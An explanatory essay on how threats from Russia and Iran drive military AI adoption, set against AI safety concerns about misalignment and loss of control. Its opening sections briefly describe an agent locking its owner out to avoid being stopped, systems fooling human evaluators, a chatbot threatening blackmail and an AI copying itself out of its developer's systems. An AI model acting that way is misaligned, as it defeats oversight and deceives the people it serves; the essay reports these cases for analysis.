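# Threats from Russia and Iran, military AI adoption, and the risk of misaligned AI

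## Two dangers and four ways in which priorities can conflict

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use to find targets, plan operations, steer weapons and sort intelligence. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025) wants more of it quickly and cites hostile states as the reason. Many AI safety researchers, who study how advanced AI could do severe harm, worry most that AI systems will pursue goals their makers did not intend and escape human control.

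### State threats and the AI that armies use

A state threat is harm that a government or its proxies could do to another country by war, sabotage, cyberattack or covert influence. British officials use the term more narrowly. MI5, the UK's domestic security service, applies it to hostile acts that go beyond normal diplomacy but stop short of armed conflict, according to Hall (2025), in *Report of the Independent Reviewer of State Threats Legislation*. Hall, a barrister who reviews these laws for Parliament, mentions two cases from 2018. Russian military intelligence officers carried out a chemical weapon attack in Salisbury, in southern England, and a failed Iranian bomb plot in Paris showed that accredited diplomats can take part in the most violent operations. The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation (2025) quotes the head of MI5 calling Iran "the state actor which most frequently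 crosses into terrorism".

Such acts are hard to distinguish from war, and governments do not always want to define the boundary. In July 2026 the British defence ministry declined to tell Parliament which Russian actions would count as armed conflict, saying that an answer would help the country's adversaries, the UK Defence Journal reported. Military planners have to prepare for both such acts and open war, so the wider meaning, which includes wars such as Russia's in Ukraine, suits them better.

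In *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, Black (2026) treats military AI as a family of general-purpose technologies. Most of the public argument concerns three of them. One is computer vision, software that recognizes objects in images. With it, a drone can pick out a vehicle in its camera feed and keep steering toward it after jamming cuts the radio link to the pilot. If the drone also selects and attacks its targets without further human action once activated, it is an autonomous weapon.

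A decision-support system sorts intelligence and proposes targets or plans for a human to approve. The main American example is Palantir's Maven Smart System, a platform for intelligence and targeting. The value of that approval depends on how people treat the system's advice. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) notes that military users have sometimes trusted earlier automation blindly and sometimes ignored its advice.

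Large language models are AI models that developers train on very large amounts of text. They answer questions and write, and they can operate software. An AI agent is a large language model that is connected to tools and carries out a task of many steps with little human input. "Frontier model" usually means one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

The two groups do not always mean the same kind of AI. Browne, of the US Air Force, and Bailey, of the National Intelligence University, write about narrow systems that do specific tasks under human supervision. They leave out artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at or above the human level. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind, in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, plan for AI that equals or beats 99 percent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical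 tasks. The two concerns overlap in frontier models, because armed forces now want the same models that safety researchers study.

### Misalignment, malfunction and misuse

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals or behaves in ways that its developers or users did not intend. For example, an AI agent asked to keep an email inbox tidy might have learned that a low count of unread messages earns approval, and start deleting messages that nobody has read. If it also changes the account password so that the owner cannot stop it, the owner has lost control of the agent, but only on a small scale, because they can still call the email provider. Loss of control in the full sense is a situation in which AI systems act outside anyone's effective control and regaining control is very costly or impossible.

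The inbox agent went wrong because its goal was a poor stand-in for what the owner wanted. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this goal misspecification and describes an experiment in which feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that answers were correct, but no better at producing correct answers. It also describes goal misgeneralization, in which a system draws the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent in a game to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. Nobody could have seen the error during training, because "get the coin" and "go to that spot" produced identical behavior.

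"Loss of control" is less settled than "misalignment". An AI policy practitioner quoted in *Signals in the Noise* (2026) calls it "poorly defined to date", and on a loose reading it already covers a chatbot that gets around one of its own guardrails. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) separates active loss of control, in which an AI system circumvents or opposes human oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people hand over important decisions because competitors do so or because they trust the system too much. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can also lose control through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it. For a military, the passive kind may be the more familiar worry, because an officer who approves every target the software proposes has less control than the procedure assumes,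 even if the system is not misaligned.

Two other kinds of failure are easy to confuse with misalignment. A loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds something to strike, can illustrate all three. Browne and Bailey use it to explain what alignment means to a soldier: the system keeps to the goals, ethical constraints and rules of engagement that commanders set, so it respects no-strike zones and does not look for targets outside its authorization. Suppose such a weapon hits a bus full of civilians.

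- If the software took the bus for a troop carrier in fog, this is a malfunction. The system failed at its task.
- If an operator chose the bus as the target and the software obeyed, this is misuse. A person directed the system to do harm.
- If the software recognized the bus and struck it inside a no-strike zone, because its training had rewarded hits and little else, this is misalignment. The system performed well at something that its commanders did not want.

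The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering, above all testing, to deal with most of what they call mistakes, where the AI system does harm without realizing it. They propose to prevent misuse by keeping dangerous capabilities away from bad actors, which involves guarding the model against theft, vetting users and monitoring their requests. They propose to address misalignment through better supervision during training and, in case that fails, security measures that treat the AI system as an untrusted insider.

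The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. Bengio and colleagues classify loss of control as a type of "malfunction", whereas Shah and colleagues distinguish misalignment from mistakes by asking whether the system knowingly went against its developer's intent. They use "knowingly" broadly enough to include an instinctive bias learned in training. One event can also belong to two categories, as when a misaligned system recruits a criminal to help it copy itself out of the developer's computers.

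Shah and colleagues define misuse as harm that a user causes against the developer's intent. Military customers complicate this definition because an army may consider a use lawful even though its supplier forbids it. The contract term "any lawful use" resolves such conflicts in the customer's favor by letting the US military use an AI product for every legal purpose, regardless of the supplier's own policy.

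People use the word "safety" for all of these concerns, which causes confusion. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) finds three ways of thinking about safety, which focus on accidents, human attackers and AI systems that are themselves hard to control. An official who has secured a model against Russian hackers may call it safe while a researcher who doubts that anyone can control it calls it unsafe, and both may be right because they mean different things by the word.

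### What "near-term" and "long-term" mix together

Discussions of AI risk often sort dangers into near-term and long-term ones. Threats from Russia and Iran seem to fit the first group, and misalignment the second. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) described two seemingly separate communities of researchers, one working on immediate problems such as privacy and biased algorithms, the other on less certain ones such as broadly superhuman AI. They thought the separation was a mistake because research directions and policies chosen now could shape long-term outcomes, and because people working on present problems could use the other community's forecasting.

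In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) found that the two labels combine four separate questions: whether the work concerns today's AI or far more advanced systems, whether it concerns immediate or distant effects on society, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. Work can be near-term on one question and long-term on another, because today's systems can have very lasting effects. They give an example of what goes wrong when people assume the answers always match. When the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned about superhuman AI, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni replied with a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon, but Bostrom's argument did not depend on its coming soon.

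None of those four questions is about who or what causes the harm. In a dispute about military AI, that matters at least as much as when the harm arrives. The first question the Federation of American Scientists wants policymakers to ask of any proposal is whether the relevant actor is a human, a human working with AI, or the AI system. People in this dispute use "near-term" and "long-term" to refer both to when a harm arrives and to whether a human adversary or the AI causes it. Separating these two distinctions gives four cases.

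| | A human adversary causes the harm | The AI system causes the harm |
|---|---|---|
| **The harm is already here** | Russian officers attack with a chemical weapon in Salisbury | A chatbot sends threats that nobody intended it to send |
| **The harm is still to come** | A hostile state uses a far more capable, obedient AI system for a catastrophic attack | An advanced AI system evades oversight and nobody can regain control |

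The usual contrast covers only the top left and bottom right of the table. Bengio and colleagues report a real example of the chatbot case, in which an early version of a leading product told a user that it could blackmail and ruin them. The harm was trivial, and they leave open whether such episodes foreshadow anything worse. In February 2026, before that summer's incidents with AI agents, they also judged that existing systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control. For the bottom left case, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that even AGI that does exactly what people want would carry a substantial risk of catastrophe, because some people would want terrible things.

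The timing of a danger can also change even if its cause does not. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that developers will build powerful AI systems by 2030, which is well within the service life of many weapons now on order. If they are right, "long-term" is a poor name for the right-hand column. Malfunctions don't fit in the table, because in a malfunction neither an enemy nor the AI system is working against anyone.

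### Four kinds of conflict

Putting one danger first doesn't necessarily mean neglecting the other. The priorities conflict only when work on one sets back work on the other, which can happen in four ways.

The simplest conflict is over money and staff, because funds or engineers assigned to one danger are unavailable for the other. Krakovna (2018), in *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, saw little such conflict between work on current AI problems and work on advanced AI, because the donors who funded research on advanced AI would mostly not have funded anything else and the two fields attracted different people. That was a reasonable view of a small field funded by philanthropy, but it applies poorly to a government, where one treasury pays for work on both dangers and the same few specialists could test a targeting system or a frontier model.

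Priorities conflict over political attention when leaders who are busy with one danger overlook the other. The best experimental evidence concerns the public. According to DIZH, a digital research program of Zurich's universities, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. They found that people who read dramatic warnings about AI stayed just as worried about its present harms. The University of Zurich presents this as a reason to drop "either-or" thinking. It is good evidence against the idea that talk of catastrophe makes citizens forget the present. Ministers and parliaments are a different matter because their time is fixed, and the experiments did not cover hostile states.

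The two dangers can also lead to conflicting requirements for the same system. An army under threat wants an effective tool soon. Anyone worried about misalignment wants tighter limits on what the tool may do and more test and evaluation, the checks a military runs before and after fielding a system to learn whether it works safely and as specified. Browne and Bailey concede that an AI system may need thousands of simulated missions before anyone has grounds to trust it, and that heavy constraints can make it less effective, but they still favor caution. Some requirements coincide, however, since commanders also want weapons that follow orders.

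Causal conflict is the deepest of the four, because the steps that meet one danger make the other worse. Arms races are the obvious candidate. In a security dilemma, one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe, so they arm in reply. If each side replies by building AI faster and checking it less, defending against a state threat raises the risk of misalignment. Extra money would not help, because it would fund more of the same race. Work on alignment may also worsen the threat from hostile states. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, which makes sense if a system that follows instructions more faithfully also does so for a hostile government that gets hold of it. They think some approaches to alignment could, in principle, avoid this side effect.

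## How the threat from Russia creates demand for military AI

Ukraine has the plainest reason of any government now putting AI into its armed forces. Danylo Tsvok, who runs the defence ministry's new AI center in Kyiv, told AP in April 2026 that AI was "not only a competitive advantage. It's about our survival." Tsvok's job is to promote the technology, however, and Ukraine has evidently survived so far without much of what he has in mind. He said in the same interview that tightly integrated machines might secure the front line in three to five years. His claim is easier to judge one battlefield problem at a time.

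### Jamming cuts the pilot's link

The Russian and Ukrainian armies both use huge numbers of small attack drones, which pilots steer by watching video from an onboard camera. The video and the pilot's commands travel by radio, and a jammer drowns these signals in noise. The jammer usually stands close to whatever it protects, so the pilot tends to lose the video in the last seconds of an attack, when steering matters most. Hunder reported in *Ukraine Rolls Out Dozens of AI Systems* (2024) that by October 2024 jamming had made manually piloted drones less effective, and Ukraine was already using dozens of domestically made AI systems to get around it.

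The solution is to let the drone steer itself for the last part of the flight. The pilot marks a vehicle while the link still works. A small onboard computer then finds that vehicle in each new camera frame, measures how far it is from the center of the picture, and corrects the course. Engineers call this terminal guidance, and it covers the final 100 to 1,000 meters, according to Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*. A person still chooses the target, so such a drone is not an autonomous weapon.

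The best-known estimates of how much autonomous guidance improves strikes come from Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to Kyiv now at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025), she wrote that autonomous navigation makes a strike three to four times as likely to succeed, raising the success rate from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. These figures agree only if the starting rate was near 20 percent, because from 10 percent the gain would be seven- or eightfold. The ranges are so loose that they look more like an informed estimate of a large improvement than the result of a controlled trial.

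Few drones had such guidance when Bondar wrote. Breaking Defense (2025) put the number at about 10,000, or 0.5 percent, and she warned that the real total might be much higher. She estimated that Ukraine wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025. The ministry's declared aim is now to equip every drone at the front "as quickly as possible", with no date given.

*The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, a more cautious account from the Institute for the Study of War in June 2025, lists terminal guidance and target locking among the predictable, specific tasks that fairly simple machine learning can often handle with little computing power. This is consistent with Bondar's numbers, because a narrow tool can be very good at its one job. But it means the drone's software is very different from the general-purpose models that worry safety researchers.

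Terminal guidance fails when the camera cannot make out the target. Bondar reports that recognition software used to work at 300 meters and now works at about one kilometer on average in combat, or two in the best conditions. Russian forces keep changing how they hide their equipment, so a model that isn't trained on new combat footage gets steadily worse.

To meet that need for fresh footage, the Ukrainian government built a secure platform, the Brave1 Dataroom, with Palantir. *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, reports that more than 100 Ukrainian companies use it to train their models on visual and thermal images of aerial targets. Many of those targets are Shaheds, Iranian-designed long-range attack drones that Russia now builds under the name Geran. A separate platform, Avengers Labs, offers 5 million frames from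 DELTA, the army's digital battlefield system, according to RBC-Ukraine's *У Міноборони створять ШІ, що прогнозуватиме дії ворога*.

The Dataroom's first task is interception. When Russia sends drones in large numbers, human pilots cannot chase them all one by one. *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom* argues that interceptors must therefore find, identify and destroy targets on their own. The ministry claims that new interceptors already do this and that one developer can automate 95 percent of the interception process. That figure describes how much of the work runs without a person, not how many Shaheds the interceptors bring down.

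### Too few soldiers

Ukraine is fighting a larger and better-resourced enemy, so any job that a machine can do at the front spares a soldier. Ground robots now carry supplies, bring out the wounded and sometimes fight. AP reported that President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said robots had carried out more than 20,000 such missions in three months of 2026, including a successful attack without any human soldiers. The count comes from the government that runs the robots, and it doesn't separate remote-controlled robots from those that steer themselves, or successful missions from failed ones.

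A remote-controlled ground robot receives commands and sends back video by radio, so jamming can stop it, as it can a drone. Mud and shell craters can stop it too. Each robot also still needs a soldier to drive it. The army needs fewer people only if one operator can supervise several robots, which requires the robots to do most of the steering themselves. Ukrainian developers are testing software for coordinated drone swarms partly for this reason.

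Software can reduce the need for skilled pilots as well as the number of people required. Steering a drone by hand into a moving vehicle takes practice, and tired or frightened pilots miss. Euromaidan Press reported that the new AI-guided drones require 30 minutes of training.

Ukraine has begun to use automated gun turrets that detect approaching drones on camera and fire at them. The air force says the turrets have made their first interceptions, including some of the jet-powered Geran-5, according to *Rusia folosește tot mai mult inteligența artificială în războiul cu drone*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. One soldier recalled that about 50 rounds brought down a Geran. His account doesn't show how often the turrets miss, and fog can hide a drone from a camera as easily as from a human gunner.

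Tsvok says Ukraine is not trying to build "killer robots" or to reach "100% autonomy". Interceptors and turrets are the easiest weapons to reconcile with that position, because the Shahed drones they shoot down carry no people. Using the same software on a drone that hunts vehicles would raise the question of whether a person or the software chooses the target.

### More images than staff can read

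Drones film the front day and night, and no headquarters has enough people to watch all the footage. Recognition software marks whatever looks like hidden equipment or soldiers in photos and video, then passes the result to an analyst. The ministry claims that this saves up to 90 percent of the time its staff spend searching images for targets, according to *It will predict the enemy's actions*, a report by the Ukrainian news agency UNN. The claim is only about speed. If the software misses a camouflaged gun, the image may never reach an analyst, so a headquarters could search faster and still miss more targets than before.

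The next step is software that advises on how to use the information. The ministry founded its Defence AI Center, also called A1, in March 2026 with British government support, and AP reports that the UK Ministry of Defence funds it. The center is developing SPECTR, a decision-support system for planning. SPECTR takes in combat data from the army's existing systems, looks for patterns, recommends courses of action and predicts what the Russians may do next. It is also meant to take over routine work at headquarters. Several combat units are testing it.

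So far, the only evidence for SPECTR is the ministry's own description. Its predictions are based on patterns in old data, so they will probably be less reliable when the enemy changes tactics, and Russian commanders who learned what the software predicts would have good reason to do something else. A wrong prediction is also harder to catch than a wrong label on a picture of a truck, because an analyst can look at the picture again. Officers who accept such predictions out of habit would be moving toward passive loss of control.

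### What Russia has fielded

Russia faces the same jamming and the same shortage of attention, and has responded in similar ways. The strongest evidence concerns the V2U drone. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, concludes that Russia has "likely" used this fully autonomous system in combat. Ukrainian specialists who examined intercepted V2Us found a computer that could run recognition and decision software, but none of the communication parts an operator would need to control the drones. In the field, V2Us flew through jamming, selected targets independently and used visual markings to coordinate in groups.

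If Bondar is right, the V2U is a fully autonomous weapon. Her judgment is independent, but it rests largely on evidence from one of the two warring parties. Still, the missing radio is more convincing evidence than a success rate because other engineers could check it.

Other Russian drones have more limited abilities. The Molniya began as a garage project of civilian engineers and volunteers, and the state paid for mass production after the design worked in battle. Rob Lee, an analyst at the US-based Foreign Policy Research Institute, told the BBC that Russia uses AI-equipped Molniyas against the city of Zaporizhzhia and AI-equipped Gerans against Kyiv. He added that their automatic target recognition still makes a significant number of errors, as UNN reported in *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026). According to Lee, Russia nevertheless plans to make more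 Gerans and cheap cruise missiles in 2027 and wants to put AI into both.

A Ukrainian air force officer responsible for air defense, cited by Adevărul, says the jet-powered Geran-4 already has machine vision to recognize and follow targets. He also sees signs of AI in Russia's raid planning, because waves of drones reach Odesa with short pauses that would be hard to coordinate by hand. The newspaper presents this second point as his own assessment, and he says the extent of Russia's AI use is hard to judge.

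The recognition errors are malfunctions rather than misalignment. Bondar finds that Russia kept deploying and revising the V2U despite the civilian casualties these errors caused. An army that tolerates such errors can field a weapon sooner than one that insists on fixing them first, and its opponents then have to decide how long they can risk testing their own weapons before fielding them.

There is little evidence about AI in Russian headquarters besides official claims. On July 17, 2026, at a meeting led by Defence Minister Andrei Belousov, the Russian defence ministry announced that its command bodies had a recommendation system based on a large language model. Officials said that staff used it every day and that it was being introduced ahead of schedule, according to La Nouvelle Tribune, a news site in Benin. It is unclear from these claims what the system recommends or whether commanders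 follow its recommendations.

Such a tool is at least within Russia's reach. Bondar describes how Russian developers adapt open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, including Llama from the United States, Mistral from France, and Qwen and DeepSeek from China. Russia's AI strategy names the United States and China as the leaders and doesn't present Russia as a competitor in frontier research. The hardware is largely foreign too. Investigators identified 705 AI-related components recovered from Russian drones. More than half came from companies headquartered in the United States, and less than 9 percent came from Chinese companies.

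The Russian threat is only a limited justification for building more powerful frontier models. Ukraine needs cheap chips, good footage and small recognition models to deal with the Russian drones now in the air, and it would need them even if nobody built a more powerful frontier model. The case for frontier models is stronger in headquarters, where both sides now want software that reads, summarizes and advises. Even there, Russia is working with models that other countries have published.

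### How Britain turned the threat into a budget

*The Strategic Defence Review 2025* (UK Government, June 2025) shows how a war abroad leads to AI spending in Britain. Three outsiders led the review (a former NATO secretary general, a retired general and a Russia specialist), and the government accepted all 62 of their recommendations. The review calls Russia "an immediate and pressing threat" and China "a sophisticated and persistent challenge". It covers Iran and North Korea together in one paragraph, as "regional disruptors".

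The reviewers expect Russia to remain dangerous in space, in cyberspace and under the sea, even though the war has temporarily weakened its land forces. They worry about China partly as a supplier, because British forces will probably face Chinese technology whoever they fight. They consider Iran dangerous because of its proxies, its nuclear program and its increasingly long-range missiles, and they also see it as a direct threat to Britain in cyberspace. The labels rank the four states by urgency and reach, whereas a ranking by strength in AI would put China first and Russia well behind.

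Britain's 2025 Strategic Defence Review argues that, since Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Britain must again be ready to fight a state with advanced forces. The fighting in Ukraine has also shown what such a war demands. In his foreword, the defence secretary wrote that drones now kill more people there than traditional artillery does, and that whoever gets new technology to their forces quickest will win. The review therefore made a shift toward autonomy and AI an "immediate priority". This lesson about technology doesn't depend on the threat from Russia, since a planner concerned about China could draw it from the same war. The reviewers also hoped for cheaper weapons and more exports.

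Two Chatham House articles on the UK Strategic Defence Review also put Russia first, alongside other concerns. *The UK Strategic Defence Review draws the right lessons from Ukraine* (2025) links the commitments on autonomous systems and digital targeting to hostile states, "specifically Russia", and to authoritarian competitors such as China. *I was part of the team behind the UK Strategic Defence Review* (2025) gives a longer list of reasons: Russia's war, American attention moving to the Indo-Pacific, and China's growing output of advanced weapons.

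The review's main AI project is the Digital Targeting Web, a network that connects sensors, decision-makers and weapons. *UK to Deploy ‘Digital Targeting Web’ and Launch New Cyber Command*, a government statement published by UKPOL, gives the example of a target found by a ship's radar or a satellite and then hit by an F-35 jet, a drone or a cyberattack. The aim is to shorten the time between a decision and a strike. The government promised the network for 2027. The review gives its budget as "more than £1bn", but an official summary, HRFCA's *The Strategic Defence Review 2025 two pager* (2025), gives it as "up to £1bn".

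The summary also promised to double investment in autonomous systems during the current Parliament. Ministers announced a combined £5 billion for drones and laser weapons, including more than £2 billion of new money for autonomous systems, according to the UK Government's *Major £5 billion technology investment accelerates UK defence innovation*.

UK Government's *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026), which funds these promises, was due in autumn 2025 but came out on June 30, 2026, after a war with Iran. It raises the budget for the targeting web to £1.8 billion over four years and provides another £5.5 billion for the networks and computing that support it. Janes (2026) reported that British soldiers had already used the web in an exercise in May 2026. But the web's full capability is now planned for 2030 to 2035, so the 2027 version can only be an early one.

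The plan allocates over £5 billion to a wide range of autonomous systems over the same four years. About a fifth of the money, £1.1 billion, is for hunting mines. Smaller sums go to weapons, including £220 million for armed drones that will fly alongside Apache attack helicopters and at least £210 million for long-range one-way munitions and attack drones. The government's stated reasons differ by program.

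| Program | Money | Reason the government gives |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantic Bastion, a network of ships, aircraft and uncrewed vessels with AI-powered sonar | £1.5 billion extra over four years | A direct response to more Russian underwater activity |
| Digital Targeting Web | £1.8 billion over four years | The war in Ukraine showed the value of fast, connected data |
| Air and missile defense of the homeland and overseas bases, with some AI in command systems | £790 million over four years | The wars in Ukraine and the Middle East |
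| Uncrewed and other naval equipment for the Strait of Hormuz | £120 million in the current financial year | Support for the multinational mission there |
| Four programs devoted to AI itself | £300 million over four years | The need to "outpace adversaries", with none named |

The plan's link to Russia is clearest at sea, where it mentions a Russian spy ship, covert submarines, and the cables and pipelines they threaten. The government justifies spending on AI itself by the need for speed, without naming an enemy. The four programs devoted to AI make up about 0.1 percent of the £298 billion the plan covers, although the larger projects include much more AI.

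One of the four is Taskforce RAID, which has £100 million to improve planning, drone swarms and intelligence analysis. It works in sprints of six to nine months, reports directly to the head of the armed forces, and has special freedoms so that delivery can keep up with development. Another £100 million goes to Project FRONTIER and related work, partly to prepare for what the government calls "Transformational AI". The reviewers had noted in 2025 that forecast timelines for AGI were getting shorter, "with profound implications for Defence". British planners are therefore considering the more advanced systems too. The plan also promises policies on dependable AI and its responsible use.

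The political pressure is mostly to move faster. The House of Lords Library describes a recurring concern that Britain may not deliver its plans quickly enough to meet growing threats and its commitments to NATO. Anyone who asks for a longer trial of a targeting system has to address that concern.

### NATO and the European Union

NATO bought its main AI system from an American company, Palantir. In March 2025 NATO's communications agency completed the purchase of a version of Palantir's Maven Smart System for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations. NATO said the purchase took only six months from the first statement of what it needed, making it one of the fastest in its history. Palantir also supplies the platform on which Ukrainian companies train their interceptors.

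The European Union has concentrated on drones. In October 2025, a month after Russian drones entered Polish airspace, the European Commission included a European Drone Defence Initiative in its *Defence Readiness Roadmap 2030*. The initiative is meant to give member states connected systems that detect, track and destroy hostile drones, with an initial capacity by the end of 2026 and full operation by the end of 2027. Its designers face much the same problem as the Ukrainian companies in the Dataroom, which is that cheap drones arrive in numbers too large for the available people to identify them all. The designers have far less combat footage, so European governments have a practical reason to want access to Ukraine's.

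## How war with Iran put AI targeting into large-scale use

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in the opening strikes. The United States said one reason for the attack was to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, which Iran denies seeking. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and Gulf states, and blocked the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil.

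The heaviest American bombing ended with a ceasefire on April 8. The two governments signed a memorandum in June, but it soon fell apart in a dispute over the strait, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026). The ceasefire collapsed in July. By early December the war had become a contest of blockades. Iran was refusing to reopen the strait until seven conditions were met, and American forces had redirected at least 163 vessels to enforce a blockade of Iranian ports, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*. CBS News' *Iran vows to break stalemate in 9-month war* reported that President Trump said he no longer wanted an agreement. Most of what the public knows about AI in this war concerns its first 38 days, before the April ceasefire.

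### From sensor feed to strike order

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were filming more than its analysts could watch. Google helped at first but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over. The project produced the Maven Smart System. The fullest public description of the system is CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, which relies heavily on Palantir's documents, official demonstrations and interviews with people who built it. This makes it more reliable on the system's intended uses than on its performance.

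Maven starts by collecting data. In 2024 the version at Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 sources, and people in the industry say the number has grown a lot since. The sources include satellite pictures, drone video, radar and intercepted signals. Many use incompatible formats, so analysts used to move between separate systems and sometimes carried printouts from one terminal to another. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the project, said his people had been spending 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. Maven puts the data from these sources on one map.

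Computer-vision models then search the imagery for possible targets, such as vehicles, and draw a yellow box on the user's screen around each one they detect. An analyst has to check whether the label is right.

If a user selects the detection as a target, another part of the software ranks nearby aircraft and other weapons by how far away they are, how soon they could strike and how much fuel they need. It can also recommend the munition and the direction of attack. The user chooses an option and can order the strike from the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this process used to take eight or nine systems.

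After a strike, drones and satellites monitor the results. According to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven can review the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. This speed is useful against an enemy that makes repairs quickly, but mistakes in the reports can carry over into the new list. For example, a missile launcher wrongly recorded as destroyed may be left off.

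The large language model in Maven has been Claude, made by the American company Anthropic. Palantir brought Claude onto classified networks under a partnership announced in November 2024. The Pentagon moved to drop Claude in 2026 after a dispute over limits on how it could use the model, and has disclosed that it also used Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. A language model lets an officer make requests in ordinary English. Klare gives the example of target lists sorted by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and ranked by strategic importance. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said that these models can also find patterns over time in thousands of detections. Other tools answer questions about uploaded documents or help decide which intelligence the United States may share with allies.

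How far Claude went beyond this in Iran is harder to establish. Hvylya's *1,000 Targets in 24 Hours*, a Ukrainian summary of reporting by *The Washington Post*, says that Maven and Claude together suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them, but does not specify which system did what. This matters because a language model that ranks targets analysts have already checked has much less influence than one that proposes targets itself.

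In all of these accounts, a person still approves the strike, so Maven is a decision-support system rather than an autonomous weapon. An analyst checks the label, and a commander, who must distinguish military from civilian objects, decides whether to attack. American doctrine also includes target vetting, in which staff check the intelligence behind a target, but this step is optional, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Critics worry that approval becomes a formality when people trust the software too readily.

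### Thirteen thousand targets

On April 8 the White House announced that American forces had struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, including 1,500 air defense targets, 1,450 industrial targets, and more than 2,000 command and control targets in Iran. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* (2026) reports that Central Command counted 1,000 targets struck on the first day.

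CSIS says Maven helped strike those first 1,000 targets and calls the number a tenfold increase over what was possible before the system existed, but does not give the earlier number. An unnamed official quoted in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* said that computer vision makes targeting ten times faster and that language models make it five times faster again. The official worked at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produced Maven's computer-vision models and so had some interest in their success.

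The number of targets is a poor measure of what AI contributed, because it also depends on how many aircraft and missiles a force has and how much it planned beforehand. The United States spent January and February assembling its largest force in the region since 2003, which gave its planners weeks to prepare for the first day. The later pace is consistent with that preparation having raised the opening figure. The total averages about 340 targets a day, roughly a third of the opening figure, and CSIS estimated 300 to 500 a day after three weeks (Al-Monitor, 2026). Maven was available throughout, so something else must explain the difference, perhaps the prepared list, the supply of munitions or a shortage of targets worth hitting.

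It is also unclear what counts as using AI. A speaker at the Council on Foreign Relations event *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran* said that all 13,000 strikes had "AI assistance". That could mean software found the target, or only that an officer looked at it on Maven's map. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Al-Monitor how Maven had performed. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) also found it unclear how, and how much, American forces were using the system in Iran. To judge AI's contribution, an outsider would need to know how many targets the software proposed first, how many of its proposals analysts rejected, and how many of the approved ones were wrong.

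The counts also don't show how long anyone spent on each decision. Many people work at once and may have approved some targets days earlier, so a thousand targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, doesn't mean each decision took 86 seconds. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the London defense institute RUSI, argues that misunderstandings about AI in the strikes have obscured the deeper question of how quickly armed forces are giving up deliberation for speed.

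The clearest evidence of a gain comes from before the war. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. The result is impressive, even though mistakes in an exercise don't kill anyone, but it is evidence only that Maven saves labor. A small staff that works as fast as a large one may also have fewer people who notice when something looks wrong.

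### The school in Minab and the Chinese ship

On the first day of the war, an American cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southeastern Iran. According to Klare, the strike killed over 170 people, most of them children. The building had once been part of a military base, and American records still listed it as a naval facility.

An analyst had flagged the change in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, according to The Decoder, which relays an investigation by the *Los Angeles Times*. But the tool had no link to the official target database, which dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entry. The database's automated replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the record. Central Command also reviewed targets before the campaign, but it remains unclear whether it carried out the optional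 vetting.

Klare's account leaves AI's part in the strike unclear. According to his summary, a preliminary Central Command assessment found that the site was put on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. But officials told *The New York Times* that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and blamed human error. Both could be right, because AI reading an outdated database could have passed on an existing error without causing it. Nobody has shown that this happened, and nothing about the strike suggests misalignment.

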